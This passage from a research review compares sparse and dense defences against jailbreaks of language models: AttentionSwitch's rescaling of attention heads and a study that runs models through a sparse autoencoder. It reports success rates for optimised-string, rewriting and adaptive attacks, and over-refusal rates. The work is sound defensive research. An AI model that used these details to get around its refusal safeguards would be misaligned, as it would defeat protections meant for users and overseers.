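Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, made a more direct comparison between a sparse intervention and its dense counterpart. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and rescales the outputs of selected attention heads while the model reads the prompt. Each head already computes a list of numbers called a query for every token. The method uses it to set the multiplier for the head's output:

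multiplier = 5^tanh(s), where s = (query · learned weights)/√(length of the query) + a learned constant

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the method can scale a head's output by a factor between one fifth and five. Training first learns multipliers for all the heads, then learns which 20% of heads to keep while adjusting their multipliers, and finally refines the multipliers of the selected heads. The training examples teach the model to refuse harmful prompts and to keep its original answers to harmless ones.

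The main version learned from 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. The harmful ones included plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks and requests with optimised strings. Testing covered nine kinds of harmful prompt, six of them absent from training. But five of those six use optimised strings, as some of the training prompts did, so only the sixth, in which a second model rewrites the request, is clearly a new family of attack.

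A version trained only on plain harmful requests provides a stricter test, because every jailbreak is unseen. Averaged over five models, it rejected 96.44% of the harmful test prompts and had an over-refusal rate of 10.3%, compared with 96.58% and 10.1% for the main version. The unmodified models rejected 71.2% of the harmful prompts and had an over-refusal rate of 8.6%.

These averages include plain requests as well as jailbreaks. The plain-only version failed to reject 0.7% of plain requests and 3.9% of jailbreaks, a gap of about 3 points, compared with about 22 points in the unmodified models. This reduction is one of the largest from any sparse method, and it came with little extra over-refusal. The main version also left average MMLU scores unchanged.

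Adaptive attacks reduced the benefit. The plain-only version rejected 93.8% of the fixed prompts from the rewriting attack, but only 81.5% when the attacker could adapt to the defended model's answers. For optimised strings, the rate fell from 95.6% to 88.9%. The unmodified models rejected 48.9% and 69.5% respectively, so much of the benefit remained.

### Selected heads compared with all heads

Obidov and colleagues also varied the share of heads that the method could rescale. This table shows the average rejection rate after training on all three kinds of harmful prompt.

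| Heads rescaled | 30 training prompts | 60 training prompts | 120 training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77.55% | 81.80% | 85.76% |
| 10% | 93.23% | 97.88% | 98.18% |
| 20% | 96.58% | 98.69% | 99.05% |
| 50% | 95.41% | 97.54% | 98.69% |
| 100% | 92.26% | 95.83% | 96.73% |

Rescaling 20% of the heads worked better than rescaling all of them, but rescaling only 1% was much worse. The advantage of 20% over all heads shrank from 4.3 points with 30 training prompts to 2.3 with 120. This is consistent with sparsity acting as regularization, since overfitting matters most when data are scarce. With 30 training prompts, both the 20% and all-head versions gave helpful answers to about 97% of ordinary harmless prompts, but the comparison did not include the harder over-refusal test.

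Each column used the same training data, so this experiment separates the effect of sparsity from that of the training data better than any of the steering studies, but it does not fully separate sparsity from how the heads were chosen. With 20% of heads rescaled and 30 training prompts, choosing the heads before learning the multipliers lowered the rejection rate to 92.65%, about the same as rescaling every head. Choosing the heads by another defence's method gave 94.73%. There was no test with randomly chosen heads.

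Replacing prompt-dependent multipliers with fixed ones had an even larger effect, reducing the rejection rate from 96.58% to 82.87% at the same sparsity. ASGuard, a defence that also rescales selected heads but uses fixed multipliers, was far weaker against adaptive attacks.

The choice of heads was fairly stable between training runs. Three runs with different random seeds shared 71% to 79% of their selected heads, compared with 20% expected by chance, and their results were almost identical. Instability, which is theoretically possible for sparse algorithms, was therefore not a serious problem here.

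The experiment does not show whether sparsity makes refusal generalize from plain requests to jailbreaks. Obidov and colleagues trained the plain-only version with 20% of heads but not with all of them, and ran the adaptive attacks only on the sparse version. The 4.3-point advantage comes from a test that mixes familiar and unseen attacks. Training an all-heads version on the same plain requests would provide the missing comparison and take little time, since the main version took about a minute to train on average.

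### Running the model through an SAE

An intervention can also be sparse without targeting refusal. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2026), Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal replaced the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction of them. They did not steer any features or train on attacks, so every attack was unseen.

They optimised strings of characters separately against six models with and without the SAE. The average success rate was 59.4% on the original models and 23.2% with an SAE. Plain harmful requests succeeded 30.9% and 16.0% of the time, so the gap between optimised attacks and plain requests fell from about 28 points to 7. A second attack, which builds strings without using gradients, also succeeded less often with the SAE. But it was too weak to be informative, because it succeeded only 20.4% of the time on the original models, less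 often than plain requests.

The improvement may reflect lost ability, with the models giving less useful answers rather than refusing more often. The study did not include a general capability benchmark, and the SAE's reconstruction error discards information that the model normally uses. On a separate collection of jailbreak prompts, attack success fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one harm classifier, but only from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another. By a third measure, based on refusal phrases, 96.0% of attacks succeeded without the SAE and 96.9% with it. That measure probably misses many refusals, but it provides no evidence that the SAE made the models refuse more often.

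Saiyed and colleagues varied sparsity directly. They took attack strings optimised against the original Gemma 2 9B, where they succeeded 77.3% of the time, and replayed them against versions with different SAEs without adapting them. The success rate was 0.9% with an SAE that used about 11 features per token and rose steadily to 21.2% with one that used about 310. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar but much smaller trend.

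Sparser SAEs usually reconstruct activations less accurately, so they change the model more. To separate the effect of sparsity from that of reconstruction error, the researchers would have needed a dense bottleneck, such as a low-rank approximation, with the same reconstruction error. The error may matter more, since sparsity had no consistent effect across the 13 SAEs tested with CC-Delta, which adds the error back after steering.
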